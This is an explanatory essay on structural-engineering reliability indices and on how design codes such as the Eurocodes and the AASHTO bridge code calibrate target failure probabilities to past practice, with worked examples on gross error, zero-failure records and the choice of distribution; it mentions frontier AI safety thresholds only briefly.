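# Notional failure probabilities: calibrating safety targets to past practice in structural codes and in frontier AI

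## What a reliability index measures and why its probability is called notional

Engineers follow structural design codes when they decide how deep a beam or how wide a foundation has to be. Nobody can know in advance the heaviest snowfall a roof will meet or the exact strength of the concrete in a particular column, so the committees that write modern codes treat both as uncertain and aim for a stated level of safety. They express that level as a reliability index, β, and each value of β corresponds to a probability of failure.

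Europe's basic rules for structural design are in *Eurocode* (2002), a standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) that is better known as EN 1990. For the beams and columns of an ordinary office or apartment building, it recommends a β of at least 3.8 over 50 years, which converts to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Engineers have to meet this target, but CEN describes such probabilities as "only notional values that do not necessarily represent the actual failure rates". The figure is therefore not meant as a forecast that about seven of every 100,000 such members will fail within 50 years.

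Frontier AI companies and some lawmakers set some safety thresholds relative to models already in use. Anyone who defends this practice by pointing to building codes first needs to know what the failure probability in a code means.

### Load, resistance and the limit state

For a beam in a roof, the load effect S is the demand that weight, snow and wind place on the beam, and the resistance R is the most it can carry. The beam survives as long as R exceeds S. The boundary R − S = 0 is its limit state, beyond which a structure no longer meets a design requirement. If the requirement is to carry the load, engineers call this an ultimate limit state. The requirement may also be milder, such as not sagging too far. "Failure" here means crossing the boundary, so a beam can fail without anything collapsing.

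Both R and S depend on several uncertain quantities, which *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) lists for a steel member. The resistance R depends on the yield strength of the steel, the dimensions of the section, and the error in the formula that calculates strength from them. The load effect S depends on the permanent weight, the variable load and the error in its own model. Once each quantity has a probability distribution, the failure probability Pf is the probability that R − S is zero or less.

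If R and S are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the difference does too, and the calculation fits on two lines:

β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(variance of R + variance of S)

Pf = Φ(−β)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. The index β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average margin of safety and failure.

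Suppose the mean load is 1 and the mean resistance is 2, in the same units. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.20 for the load and 0.10 for the resistance, so both standard deviations are 0.2. Then β = (2 − 1)/√(0.04 + 0.04) = 3.54. Although the structure is on average twice as strong as it needs to be, its calculated probability of failure, Pf, is about 2 in 10,000.

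β can also be read as a distance. The most likely combination of load and resistance on the limit state is the one where both equal 1.5, which puts the load 50 per cent above its average and the resistance 25 per cent below its own. Each is 2.5 standard deviations from its mean, so by Pythagoras the distance from the average case to this point is √(2.5² + 2.5²), which is again 3.54. Engineers call this combination the design point, and they usually approximate β by searching for it, a technique known as the first-order reliability method.

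Real loads are rarely normal. The heaviest snowfall in 50 years, for instance, has a long upper tail. In such cases the analyst works out Pf first and converts it afterwards, using the definition in JCSS's *Reliability*, a chapter of the Probabilistic Model Code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS):

β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf)

β is then simply another way of writing Pf, on a scale that spares everyone the strings of zeros. The conversion below comes from CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), the draft of the second-generation standard that the committee sent out for comment.

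| Reliability index β | Failure probability Pf | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10⁻¹ | 1 in 10 |
| 2.33 | 10⁻² | 1 in 100 |
| 3.09 | 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.72 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.75 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1 million |
| 5.20 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 million |

A small change in the reliability index produces a large change in the failure probability. To raise the index in the example from 3.54 to CEN's 3.8, a designer would have to increase the mean resistance by 5 per cent, from 2 to about 2.10. This would cut the calculated failure probability by almost two-thirds, from about 20 in 100,000 to about 7. Similarly, a modest error in the assumed strength of a material can multiply Pf several times over.

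Engineers use "reliability" in two senses. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), separates a broad sense, which includes durability and everyday serviceability, from a narrow one that concerns only how designers deal with uncertainty. The index β measures reliability in the narrow sense.

### Partial factors

Few engineers ever calculate β for a building. They meet the target by using the code's partial factors, which multiply the loads and divide the strengths, so they don't have to work with probabilities.

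In the example, such factors come from the design point, where load and resistance are both 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by the mean load gives a load factor of 1.5, and dividing the mean resistance by 1.5 gives a strength factor of 1.33. An engineer can then reproduce a β of 3.54 by simple arithmetic, multiplying the mean load by the first factor, dividing the mean resistance by the second and checking that the two results are equal. Real codes apply their factors to characteristic values, which are already cautious, instead of means. The characteristic strength of concrete or timber is the strength that 95 per cent of specimens should exceed.

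CEN generalises the step with rounded weights, 0.7 for the load side and 0.8 for the resistance side. At a target of 3.8, the load should have a chance of Φ(−0.7 × 3.8), about 4 in 1,000, of exceeding its design value. The resistance should have a chance of Φ(−0.8 × 3.8), about 1 in 1,000, of falling below its design value. Neither event is especially rare, but Pf is very small because the design must have a margin against both together.

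Most European engineers know by heart the factors 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones. Formichi (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, a presentation by the chair of the committee responsible for EN 1990, quotes the JRC's judgement that designs with these factors meet β = 3.8 (about 7 in 100,000) on average "with sufficient accuracy". Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, computed β for 810 design cases covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. Weighted by how common each case is, the average was 3.74 under the simplest of the three rules that CEN offers for combining loads. Individual cases designed to the same rules ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and 3 in a million. So even as a calculated quantity, 7 in 100,000 is only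 near the middle of a wide range, and the probability for any one beam can be much higher or lower.

### The target for an ordinary building

A failure probability needs a stated period, because a building is more likely to face an extreme snowfall in 50 winters than in one.

CEN recommends two minimum values of the reliability index β for the same ordinary building, 3.8 for a period of 50 years and 4.7 for one year. Both are meant to describe the same physical strength. A β of 4.7 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million, and 50 such years add up to about 65 in a million, which corresponds to a β of roughly 3.8. The addition works only if failures in different years are independent of one another. That is doubtful for strength, since a weak column is weak every year. CEN concedes in the notes to the 2020 draft that where strength and self-weight persist from year to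 year, a 50-year value of 3.8 goes with a one-year value below 4.7.

The targets depend on the consequences of failure. CEN raises the 50-year minimum to 4.3 for grandstands and concert halls and lowers it to 3.3 for greenhouses and farm buildings that people seldom enter. National authorities may choose differently, although Formichi still presents 3.8 as the "central" reference value for the second generation. If the load of 1 in the worked example is the largest that the structure will meet in 50 years, its β of 3.54 falls between the minimums for a greenhouse and an office block.

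JCSS's *Target Reliability*, another chapter of the Probabilistic Model Code, gives a target index of 4.2 over one year for the most common design situation, which includes office and apartment buildings. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. CEN's one-year target probability for much the same buildings is ten times lower. CEN based its target largely on building tradition, while the JCSS weighed costs against benefits. This tenfold gap between two expert bodies is a first reason to be careful about reading either number as a collapse rate.

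### What the committees disclaim

Annex C of the 2002 standard gives the warning twice. In the note about "notional values", CEN adds that the numbers are operational values for calibrating codes and comparing the reliability of structures. After the table of targets, CEN explains that the actual frequency of failure is "significantly dependent upon human error", which partial factor design leaves out, so β "does not necessarily provide an indication of the actual frequency of structural failure".

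The JCSS draws the boundary in a different place, with the same effect. Its targets apply to structures "as designed (not as built)" and exclude failures due to human error, ignorance or non-structural causes. It also divides the required reliability into assumptions about quality assurance, meant to keep out gross errors, and "formal failure probability requirements", which hold only if those assumptions are true. The 1 in 100,000 therefore applies to a structure whose drawings are correct and which was built to match them.

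The second generation of the Eurocodes keeps the disclaimer. In the 2020 draft, CEN states that, because reliability requirements do not account for human errors, "failure probabilities are not directly related to the observed failure rates". This is slightly firmer than the "not necessarily" of 2002. Formichi reproduces the general rules on structural reliability from the finished standard, CEN's *Eurocode* (2023). They call for measures to avoid gross human errors, and a note adds that the document "does not make allowance for gross human errors". The exclusion is therefore in the main text of the standard. Both generations matter for now because BSI, the British standards body, treats the first as the applicable one in the United Kingdom until 30 March 2028, unless an authority or a project specification provides otherwise.

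The committees most often cite human error as the reason Pf is notional, but two other features of the calculation also make it differ from the recorded rate of collapses. The first is that CEN's reliability requirements, as CEN notes, relate to structural members. If one beam in a floor passes its limit state, the floor may stay up because neighbouring beams take over the load, and nobody would then record a collapse.

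The other feature is the choice of distributions. JCSS wants analysts to calculate Pf with standardised distribution types, so that two analysts studying the same beam get comparable answers. The calculations behind CEN's 2002 targets used normal distributions for variable loads such as snow and wind "for simplicity", although CEN adds that extreme-value distributions would have been more appropriate. Nadolski and colleagues accordingly write of a "calculated (notional) failure probability", and they cite the international standard ISO 2394 for the rule that a specified failure probability has meaning only together with the models that produced it.

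### Gross error

A gross error is a human or organisational mistake in design, construction or use that puts a structure outside the assumptions of its safety calculation. CEN's 2020 draft defines it as resulting from ignorance or oversight and causing "a fundamental change in the behaviour or a fundamental reduction in reliability" of the structure.

Not every mistake is a gross error. Steel bars a few millimetres out of place are part of the ordinary scatter of construction, which the distributions for dimensions and resistance can cover. Leaving the bars out altogether is a gross error, because no distribution in the calculation describes a beam without its reinforcement. A gross error breaks at least one of the conditions that CEN lists as assumptions behind its rules: qualified and experienced designers, reasonable skill and care, adequate supervision on site and in the factory, materials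 as specified, proper maintenance, and use in line with the design.

The effect on the true probability is easy to write down:

P(failure) = P(failure without gross error) × P(no gross error) + P(failure given gross error) × P(gross error)

A code's Pf estimates the first factor on the right and leaves out the second product, which can be larger than Pf itself. In the earlier example, the calculated failure probability was 2 in 10,000. An omission that halved the mean resistance from 2 to 1, and left its coefficient of variation unchanged, would make the mean resistance equal to the mean load. β would then be 0, and the structure would have an even chance of failing. If one structure in 1,000 had such an omission (a frequency invented for illustration), these structures would add 5 failures in 10,000, more than twice what the calculation predicts for all the sound ones. Engineers who study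 collapses attribute most of them to errors of this kind.

Code writers address gross errors through checking rather than partial factors. In its 2002 standard, CEN accepts that designers check their own work for the lowest reliability class. Ordinary buildings need a check by someone else in the same organisation, and for grandstands and concert halls CEN recommends a check by a separate organisation. These checks do not enter β, so a design that an independent firm has checked line by line can have the same calculated failure probability as one that nobody has checked.

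## How a code committee derives a target from existing designs

A code committee usually derives a target β, such as 3.8, from structures that engineers already accept. It calculates β for designs that satisfy the old code, picks a typical value, and sets the new partial factors so that new designs have a β close to that value. Engineers call this calibration to past practice. The committee can't take the target directly from collapse statistics, because gross errors cause most collapses.

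Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, finds no formal targets in codes before 1970 and dates their arrival to after 1985. Earlier codes relied on a factor of safety. NIST's retrospective *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* gives the example of an engineer who keeps stresses below 60 per cent of the yield stress, which implies a factor of 5/3. Nobody knew the risk of failure at that factor. The factor expressed the judgement of the standard's writers, which calibration converts into a value of β.

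### From existing designs to a target

The committee starts by choosing designs that represent what engineers build under the old code. It needs a range of materials, members (such as beams, columns and walls) and load ratios. Load ratios matter because the load on a light roof that carries mostly snow is more uncertain than the load on a heavy floor that carries mostly its own weight. The designs normally exist only on paper, and each is just strong enough to pass the old rules.

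The committee then has to agree on statistics for the loads and strengths, since the values of β depend on them. In *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell did this for most common building materials. For a steel beam in bending, they used a mean strength of 1.07 times the value in the specification, with a coefficient of variation of 0.13. For a concrete beam with the stronger of two common grades of reinforcement, they used 1.05 and 0.11.

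After that, computing β is routine. Suppose the old code allows three versions of the structure in the worked example, with mean resistances of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The mean load is still 1, and the coefficients of variation are still 0.20 for load and 0.10 for resistance.

| Mean resistance ÷ mean load | β | Calculated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.97 | 147 in 100,000 |
| 2.0 | 3.54 | 20 in 100,000 |
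| 2.2 | 4.04 | 3 in 100,000 |

The strongest design is only 22 per cent stronger than the weakest, yet its calculated failure probability is about 50 times lower. The old code treated all three as equally acceptable.

The average of the three indices is 3.52, so 3.5 is a natural target. To find the ratio r that meets it, the committee solves

(r − 1) / √(0.01r² + 0.04) = 3.5

and gets r = 1.99. New designs would need almost exactly as much strength as the average old design, so the building industry would hardly notice the change.

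Calculated safety would still improve. If the three old designs are equally common, their average failure probability is 57 in 100,000, and the weakest design accounts for almost nine-tenths of that. If every design had a β of 3.5, the average would be 23 in 100,000. Evening out the strength therefore removes more than half of the calculated failures without using more material, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

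A committee doesn't have to use the average β, however. If it wanted to hold the average failure probability at 57 in 100,000, it would set the target at about 3.25 and the ratio at 1.90. If it considered the weakest accepted design good enough, it would set them at 2.97 and 1.8. Nowak and Kaszyńska, in *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures*, permit using the lowest calculated β as the target where engineers have reported no problems with a class of structures. A committee could defend any of these targets as calibrated to past practice, although the lowest allows six times the failure probability of the highest.

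### From the target to partial factors

Many sets of partial factors can meet the same target for a single design situation. In the example, a load factor of 1.50 and a strength factor of about 1.33 produce the required ratio of 1.99, as do factors of 1.20 and 1.66. Choosing the factors becomes difficult when one set has to serve many situations.

Köhler's lecture notes *Calibration* (2020) give the example of a beam that carries an evenly spread permanent load and a variable load at midspan. The target is a reliability index, β, of 4.2 for one year. At a span of 6 metres, factors of 1.05 on strength, 1.34 on the permanent load and 1.44 on the variable load meet the target. Factors of 1.18, 1.10 and 1.31 also meet it, because both sets lead to the same beam. On a longer beam, the permanent load accounts for more of the bending, and the same factors no longer give a β of 4.2. A code would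 therefore need different factors for each span to always meet the target.

Code writers look instead for the one set that comes closest overall. They minimise a weighted sum of squares:

M(γ) = Σ wᵢ [βᵢ(γ) − βₜ]²

Here γ is the set of partial factors, βᵢ(γ) is the reliability index that those factors give in design situation i, βₜ is the target, and the weight wᵢ reflects the importance of situation i. Because the differences from the target are squared, a few large ones count for more than many small ones, and too much safety counts against the factors as heavily as too little.

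Köhler's best set of partial factors for a range of equally weighted spans is 1.08 on strength, 1.38 on permanent load and 1.35 on variable load. The squared misses add up to 0.026. With a single overall safety factor, the best value is 1.88. Changing that factor moves the whole curve of β up or down but can't flatten it, which is a good reason for a code to have several partial factors even though one would be simpler.

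The National Bureau of Standards used a slightly different sum, which compared strengths instead of indices. For each situation, its four engineers subtracted the strength that the proposed factors would produce from the strength that the target β requires, then squared the difference and weighted it. They knew they could have penalised shortfalls in strength more heavily than excesses, or included lifetime costs, but they preferred a simple function for a first attempt.

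The engineers also used judgement in choosing the weights, which were their best estimates, made without extensive data, of how often each load ratio occurs. The results depended more on the range of ratios than on the weights within it. They also fixed the factor on dead load (the permanent weight) at 1.2, although their calculations suggested about 1.10. With that factor fixed, the rule for an ordinary floor became 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load from people and furniture.

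### Buildings in Canada and the United States

Siu, Parimi and Lind described an early version of the procedure in *Practical Approach to Code Calibration* (1975). They applied it to the proposed 1975 National Building Code of Canada, covering 11 limit states in four construction technologies. Their scheme kept predetermined levels of safety for each limit state, and each limit state could have its own set of reference designs.

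At the time of the American calibration five years later, separate committees wrote the rules for steel, concrete and timber. Each might have adopted its own load factors, which would have caused confusion in any building that mixes materials. The four engineers therefore proposed a common set of load factors and left the strength factors to each material's committee.

They calculated β over a 50-year period for members that just met the 1979 specifications. The profession had accepted all of these designs, but their β values varied widely. Under dead and live load, typical values were 2.5 for steel beams, 2.8 for concrete beams, 2.2 to 2.6 for laminated timber beams and 3.1 to 3.4 for concrete columns. A concrete beam with the minimum shear reinforcement had a β of only 2.0, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 2 in 100. A brick wall built under inspection had a β of 7.4,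 which corresponds to less than one in a trillion, and the same wall built without inspection had a β of 4.7.

The engineers took the targets from the middle of this range, where many beams and columns lay and where they saw general agreement in the profession that designs were satisfactory. They wanted the new rules to produce designs that were "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as the old ones.

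| Loads acting together | β of typical beams in 1979 | Target β | Failure probability at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead load with live load or snow | 2.5 to 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.35 in 1,000 |
| Dead load, live load and wind | about 2 where wind dominates, higher elsewhere | 2.5 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Dead load, live load and earthquake | 1.5 to 2.1 | 1.75 | 40 in 1,000 |

The calculated failure probability for earthquakes is about 30 times that for ordinary gravity loads, though nobody had decided that people should bear more risk from earthquakes than from snow. The engineers attributed the lower reliability under wind to the codes they were calibrating against, which let designers raise the allowable stress by a third, or reduce the combined loads by a quarter, when wind acted. They attributed the lower reliability under earthquakes to the high variability of the load.

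They suspected that the gap was partly an artefact of the analysis, which ignored, for instance, that cladding takes some of the wind load and that members can pass load to one another. They carried the lower β over into the new targets because structures did not seem to suffer from it. They said the profession could justify the difference, explain it, or remove it by raising the wind and earthquake loads, but they considered their report the wrong place to settle the matter.

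The load factors entered the American loading standard in 1982. According to NIST, they remained essentially unchanged through the 1998 edition, and Australia, Japan, South Africa and other countries adopted similar load combinations. A provisional judgement about what was typical in 1979 thus influenced building codes in much of the world.

### American bridges

Andrzej Nowak did the corresponding work for the bridge code of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). AASHTO (2010) gives the target as a β of 3.5 over a 75-year design life, which is a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, and equates this with a β of 4.6 for a single year. The Missouri Department of Transportation notes that the target applies to one girder. Most bridges have several girders side by side.

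*Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007) describes how thin the data were. The analysts judged the American truck-weight records of the 1980s inadequate or flawed, so they used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario, in which the surveyors had tried to pick out heavy trucks. The analysts treated the sample as two weeks of traffic and extrapolated to the heaviest load in 75 years, a period almost 2,000 times as long.

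The project's terms also required them to assume that maintenance would preserve a bridge's original strength and that truck weights would not grow. For dead load, they replaced Ontario's coefficients of variation with larger National Bureau of Standards values, which Kulicki and colleagues describe as including human error. The distinction between the scatter that β covers and the mistakes it leaves out is therefore less clear in practice than in the code texts.

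Nowak and Kaszyńska list the results for girders in bending. Under the old specifications, β ranged from 1.90 to 4.07, depending mainly on the span and the distance between girders. Girders 18 metres long and 1.8 metres apart had values of 3.4 to 3.6, close to the eventual target. Under the new code, β ranges only from 3.68 to 4.32, so calibration made safety far more uniform.

The new code is also stricter than past practice, even though the committee took its target from past practice. The unweighted average of the listed values rises from 3.2 to 4.0, which reduces the calculated failure probability by a factor of about 25, and every new girder in the list exceeds the target of 3.5.

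Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, recalculated the factors because the originals rested on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s. The first calibration also covered only girder bridges, and a record for one type of bridge doesn't automatically apply to another. Aspire's *Calibration of Rating Factors for Segmental Bridges* describes separate work for concrete bridges assembled from segments.

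### The Eurocodes and the national targets before them

By the mid-1980s, several countries had published targets. Vrouwenvelder's slides list 3.0 for the United States, 3.3 for Belgium, 3.6 for the Netherlands, 4.2 for Scandinavia and 4.7 for Germany. At first sight, the German target seems to require a failure probability about 1,000 times lower than the American one.

Most of that gap comes from the reference periods, which are 50 years for the American 3.0 and one year for the German 4.7. A 1981 German study by König and Hosser gives 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years. Comparing the two 50-year values, 3.8 and 3.0, shrinks the gap to a factor of about 19 in failure probability. That is still large for two countries where buildings rarely collapse. Different statistics and different choices of what to call typical could produce such a gap even if the buildings were the same.

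The German pair matches the values CEN later recommended for ordinary buildings, and Köhler traces the standard's rounded weights for load and resistance to 1981 work by König and others. CEN relied largely on building tradition, so the European target has the same kind of origin as the American one, although the number is different.

The revision of the Eurocodes applied the same method to the existing Eurocodes. Köhler describes a study of the partial factors for wind, snow and live load in which the target was the average β of designs under the existing code of 2002. Analysts can use such a target to find which materials or loads deviate from the average and bring them closer to it, but they can't tell whether the average itself is too high or too low, because they measure everything against it. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*,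 report that the target levels for the second generation of Eurocodes are still under discussion.

### The argument from accepted performance

Calibration only makes sense if the old designs are a sound standard. Its supporters argue that they are, because many such structures are in daily use, few have failed, and the public and the profession have accepted the resulting level of safety. If the old rules had been badly unsafe, they argue, more structures would have failed by now.

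Nowak and Kaszyńska reason that if a class of structures has no reported problems, the code behind it is "adequate, and possibly conservative". A 2008 column in the bridge magazine Aspire similarly says that the level of safety in older American specifications was unknown, but "bridges apparently are safe enough as failures are very few".

*Reliability Calibration of Bridge Design Code* (1986) gives a stronger version of the argument from past practice. The American bridge code had produced safe designs even though legal truck loads had increased greatly and maintenance had declined. A record under worsening conditions is better evidence than one under the conditions the designers expected, because it shows that the designs had spare capacity.

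Supporters also favor calibrating to existing designs because those designs are available. In principle, a committee could instead derive the best target from the cost of extra strength and the consequences of failure, but Nowak and Kaszyńska find that the necessary data are hard to obtain. The National Bureau of Standards added that codes evolve and that committees should change them cautiously. A target near current practice limits the damage if the new statistics turn out to be wrong.

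This is a good argument for continuing to build in roughly the same way, but a weaker one for any particular value of β. The record reflects the whole practice, including the checking, the workmanship and the loads that actually occurred, whereas β describes only what the calculation covers. Practice in 1979 also included β values from 1.5 to more than 7, so a committee can't justify choosing 3.0 by acceptance alone.

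Judging designs by whether they have been accepted also reveals weakness more readily than excess strength, because a collapsed floor leads to an investigation, while nobody investigates a brick wall for being far stronger than it needs to be. A committee that relies on satisfactory performance may therefore preserve a good deal of unnecessary strength, a possibility covered by the phrase "possibly conservative".

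Even the claim that existing structures have performed satisfactorily needs care. In NIST's retrospective, Ellingwood writes that investigators found deficiencies in the codes of the time after a series of disasters, including the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, which brought down part of a hospital. This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 decision to keep the lower earthquake target on the ground that structures seemed to have no problems. Floors carry ordinary gravity loads every day, but a given building may never experience a strong earthquake, so a lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that its earthquake design is adequate.

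Ellingwood writes that judgement based on past performance works well as long as technology is stable or changes slowly and the people who write standards have time to learn from experience. He thinks that rapid changes in design and construction have made it harder to defend safety factors that rest on experience alone. He considers reliability analysis useful partly because it lets engineers apply past experience to new designs systematically.

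### What a record without failures can show

A record with no failures can be used to put an upper bound on the annual failure rate. If every structure has the same probability p of failing in any one year, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n structure-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this chance is about 5 per cent when p = 3/n, and lower when p is higher. This makes 3/n a 95 per cent upper bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

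For example, 10,000 buildings that stand for 30 years without a failure provide 300,000 structure-years. The upper bound is then 1 in 100,000 a year, which happens to equal the JCSS target for office and apartment buildings. Supporting CEN's one-year figure of 1.3 in a million would take about 2.3 million structure-years, or 46,000 buildings with no failures in 50 years.

The result is only an upper bound, and it would be the same whether the true rate were just below it or a thousand times lower. Suppose a city has 2,000 buildings of each of the three designs in the worked example, and none fails in 50 years. Each group supplies 100,000 structure-years, which gives a bound of 3 in 100,000 a year. If the load in the example is the largest in 50 years, the calculated rate is about 3 in 100,000 a year for the weakest design and about 0.05 in 100,000 for the strongest. The city would still get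 the same bound for all three designs, and would have no reason from this record to choose 3.5 as a target over 3.0 or 4.0.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so observers have to count failures reliably, including partial ones that an owner repairs without telling anyone. The count also includes failures from every cause, not only those that β describes.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose the 10,000 buildings are all in one mountain valley. They have accumulated 300,000 structure-years but have been through only 30 winters, and the same snow falls on every roof. If a snowfall heavy enough to bring down hundreds of roofs had a probability of 1 in 50 each year, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that none had occurred in those 30 winters. Applying the rule of three to winters instead of buildings gives a bound of only 1 in 10 a year. A design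 flaw that all the buildings share causes the same problem, because more copies of the building add little independent evidence.

The bound also holds only for structures and conditions like those in the record. Engineers can learn little about corrosion in a building's sixtieth year from thirty years of experience with new buildings, and they can't infer that a bridge will carry heavier trucks from its safe record with lighter ones. A new type of structure has no structure-years of its own, so engineers who apply an old target to it have to argue separately that the old record is relevant.

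## Why the calculated probability is a convention and when comparisons survive it

The worked example has so far assumed that load and resistance are both normally distributed. An engineer could just as reasonably have chosen the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. A lognormal variable is never negative and has a longer upper tail than a normal one.

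The choice between the normal and lognormal distributions makes almost no difference for ordinary loads but a large difference for extreme ones. The load in the example has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its chance of exceeding 1.2 is 16 per cent under the normal distribution and 15 per cent under the lognormal. Its chance of exceeding 1.8 is about 3.2 in 100,000 under the normal and 108 in 100,000 under the lognormal, which is 34 times as high.

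Failures come from these tails, where engineers have almost no data. Even if the lognormal distribution were right, a load above 1.8 would occur only about once in 900 observations. If the load is defined as the largest in 50 years, a single site supplies one observation every 50 years. Engineers can pool many sites and extrapolate from yearly maxima, but extrapolating requires assuming a type of distribution, and they don't know which type is right.

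JCSS's *Annex C*, a guide to reliability analysis, warns that results can be very sensitive to the tail of the probability distribution, which depends mainly on the type of distribution the analyst adopts. JCSS's *Annex D*, which deals with the meaning of probabilities, says that settling the type would take an unrealistic amount of data, collected while conditions stayed the same. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, a comparison of the Eurocode's rules for combining loads, also found that the calculated reliability of designs depends strongly on the assumed statistics.

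### Fixing the distributions by agreement

Code writers standardise the tails of probability distributions because data can't determine them. The JCSS lets an analyst depart from its standard distribution types only in special situations, and only after testing the alternative against representative data.

Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, compare this with materials testing, where two results are comparable only if both laboratories used the same method. They note that the smaller the failure probability, the harder it is to find reasonable models that give the same value, so they want codes to standardise at least the tails of the distributions. They also quote Allin Cornell, one of the four engineers behind the American calibration, who suggested in 1975 that progress might consist of refining "rules for a game". The rules would capture just enough reality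 to protect the public from poor work and to let a competent designer compare a new design with familiar ones.

An agreed distribution can also be cautious. When two types fit the data equally well, the JCSS recommends the one that gives the lower reliability, with a heavier lower tail for strength or a heavier upper tail for load. In the worked example, the cautious choice is a normal distribution for strength and a lognormal one for load. With these, the middle design (mean resistance 2) has a failure probability of about 87 in 100,000, compared with 20 in 100,000 when both variables are normal. The rule is sensible for design, but it raises the calculated probability whenever more than one type fits the data equally well.

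### Why the error cancels

The three accepted designs from the calibration example can be recalculated with lognormal variables that have the same means and variances as before. If V_R and V_S are the coefficients of variation of resistance and load, the index is

β = [ln(mean of R / mean of S) + ½ ln((1 + V_S²)/(1 + V_R²))] / √(ln(1 + V_R²) + ln(1 + V_S²))

| Mean resistance ÷ mean load | β, normal | Failures in 100,000, normal | β, lognormal | Failures in 100,000, lognormal |
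|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.97 | 147 | 2.72 | 330 |
| 2.0 | 3.54 | 20 | 3.19 | 71 |
| 2.2 | 4.04 | 3 | 3.62 | 15 |

With lognormal variables, the average β is about 3.18, so a committee that preferred them would adopt that as its target instead of 3.5. The notional failure probability at the target would be about 7 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000, and the committee would seem to be accepting three times the risk. But its target would still require a mean resistance of 1.99 times the mean load, so it would approve the same buildings as the committee with the 3.5 target.

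A committee uses its distributions twice. It first converts the strength of the old designs into values of the index β, and later converts the target β back into a required strength. If the assumed tail is too thin, the old designs get too high an index, and the target is too high by about the same amount. The error cancels in the conversion back to strength. The index is therefore a relative measure that compares a new design with accepted ones, provided that the same assumptions apply to all of them.

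Comparisons of probabilities are less robust than comparisons of strength. The two conventions rank the three designs in the same order, but the weakest is 54 times as likely to fail as the strongest under the normal convention and 23 times as likely under the lognormal one. An engineer can therefore trust the ranking of these designs much more than an estimate of how many times safer one is than another. Giving every design the target β also helps less under the lognormal convention, removing a little under half of the calculated failures instead of about 60 per cent.

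Broccardo and Royset also point out, in *Beyond the Design Point*, that two systems may have the same failure probability but fail through different mechanisms and with different severity. One beam might sag slightly past its limit state while another with the same β breaks without warning, so β alone is not enough to compare their safety.

### Where the cancellation fails

The error cancels only if the new design resembles the old ones. Suppose a manufacturer introduces a material whose strength has a coefficient of variation of 0.20 instead of 0.10. The load stays the same, and each committee applies the target it took from the old designs. The committee that assumes normal variables, with a target of 3.5, requires a mean resistance 3.65 times the mean load, while the committee that assumes lognormal variables, with a target of 3.18, requires only 2.44 times the mean load.

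The two codes agreed on the old material, but the normal committee's code now requires 50 per cent more strength than the lognormal committee's. An engineer using normal variables would calculate a failure probability of 32 in 10,000 for the lognormal committee's design, about 14 times the normal target. An engineer using lognormal variables would calculate about 2 in a million for the normal committee's design, almost 400 times lower than the lognormal target.

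The disagreement grows with the distance from the calibrated material:

| Coefficient of variation of strength | Required ratio, normal (β = 3.5) | Required ratio, lognormal (β = 3.18) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 0.10 (calibrated) | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.12 | 2.14 | 2.06 |
| 0.15 | 2.48 | 2.18 |
| 0.20 | 3.65 | 2.44 |

When the coefficient of variation of strength is 0.12, the two requirements differ by 4 per cent, which hardly matters in practice. The lognormal distribution has a heavier upper tail than the normal and a thinner lower tail, so it makes extreme loads more likely and extreme weakness less likely. Loads cause most of the risk when strength hardly varies, so the lognormal convention is stricter for a very uniform material. When strength varies a lot, weak specimens cause most of the risk. The calibration balanced the two effects of the tails for a coefficient of variation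 of 0.10, and the balance holds only near that value.

Ditlevsen and Madsen consider the normal model hardly reasonable for strength once the coefficient of variation exceeds about 0.15, because the model gives some probability to negative strength. In their formula, the required ratio goes to infinity as the coefficient of variation approaches 1/β. For a target β of 3.5, this limit is about 0.29, and above it no amount of extra strength would meet the target. This is a fault in the model, since using more of a variable material does make a structure safer.

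In this case an engineer could reject the normal model on physical grounds and keep the lognormal one. Usually the choice is less clear. Two plausible models can give the same results for every accepted design but different results for a new one, in which case an engineer can't use past practice to choose between them.

### A ranking device or a degree of belief

Reliability engineers have argued for decades about what the calculated probability means. Ove Ditlevsen subtitled a 1988 report "Hocus Pocus or Objective Modelling", and Elms and Turkstra published *A critique of reliability theory* in 1992.

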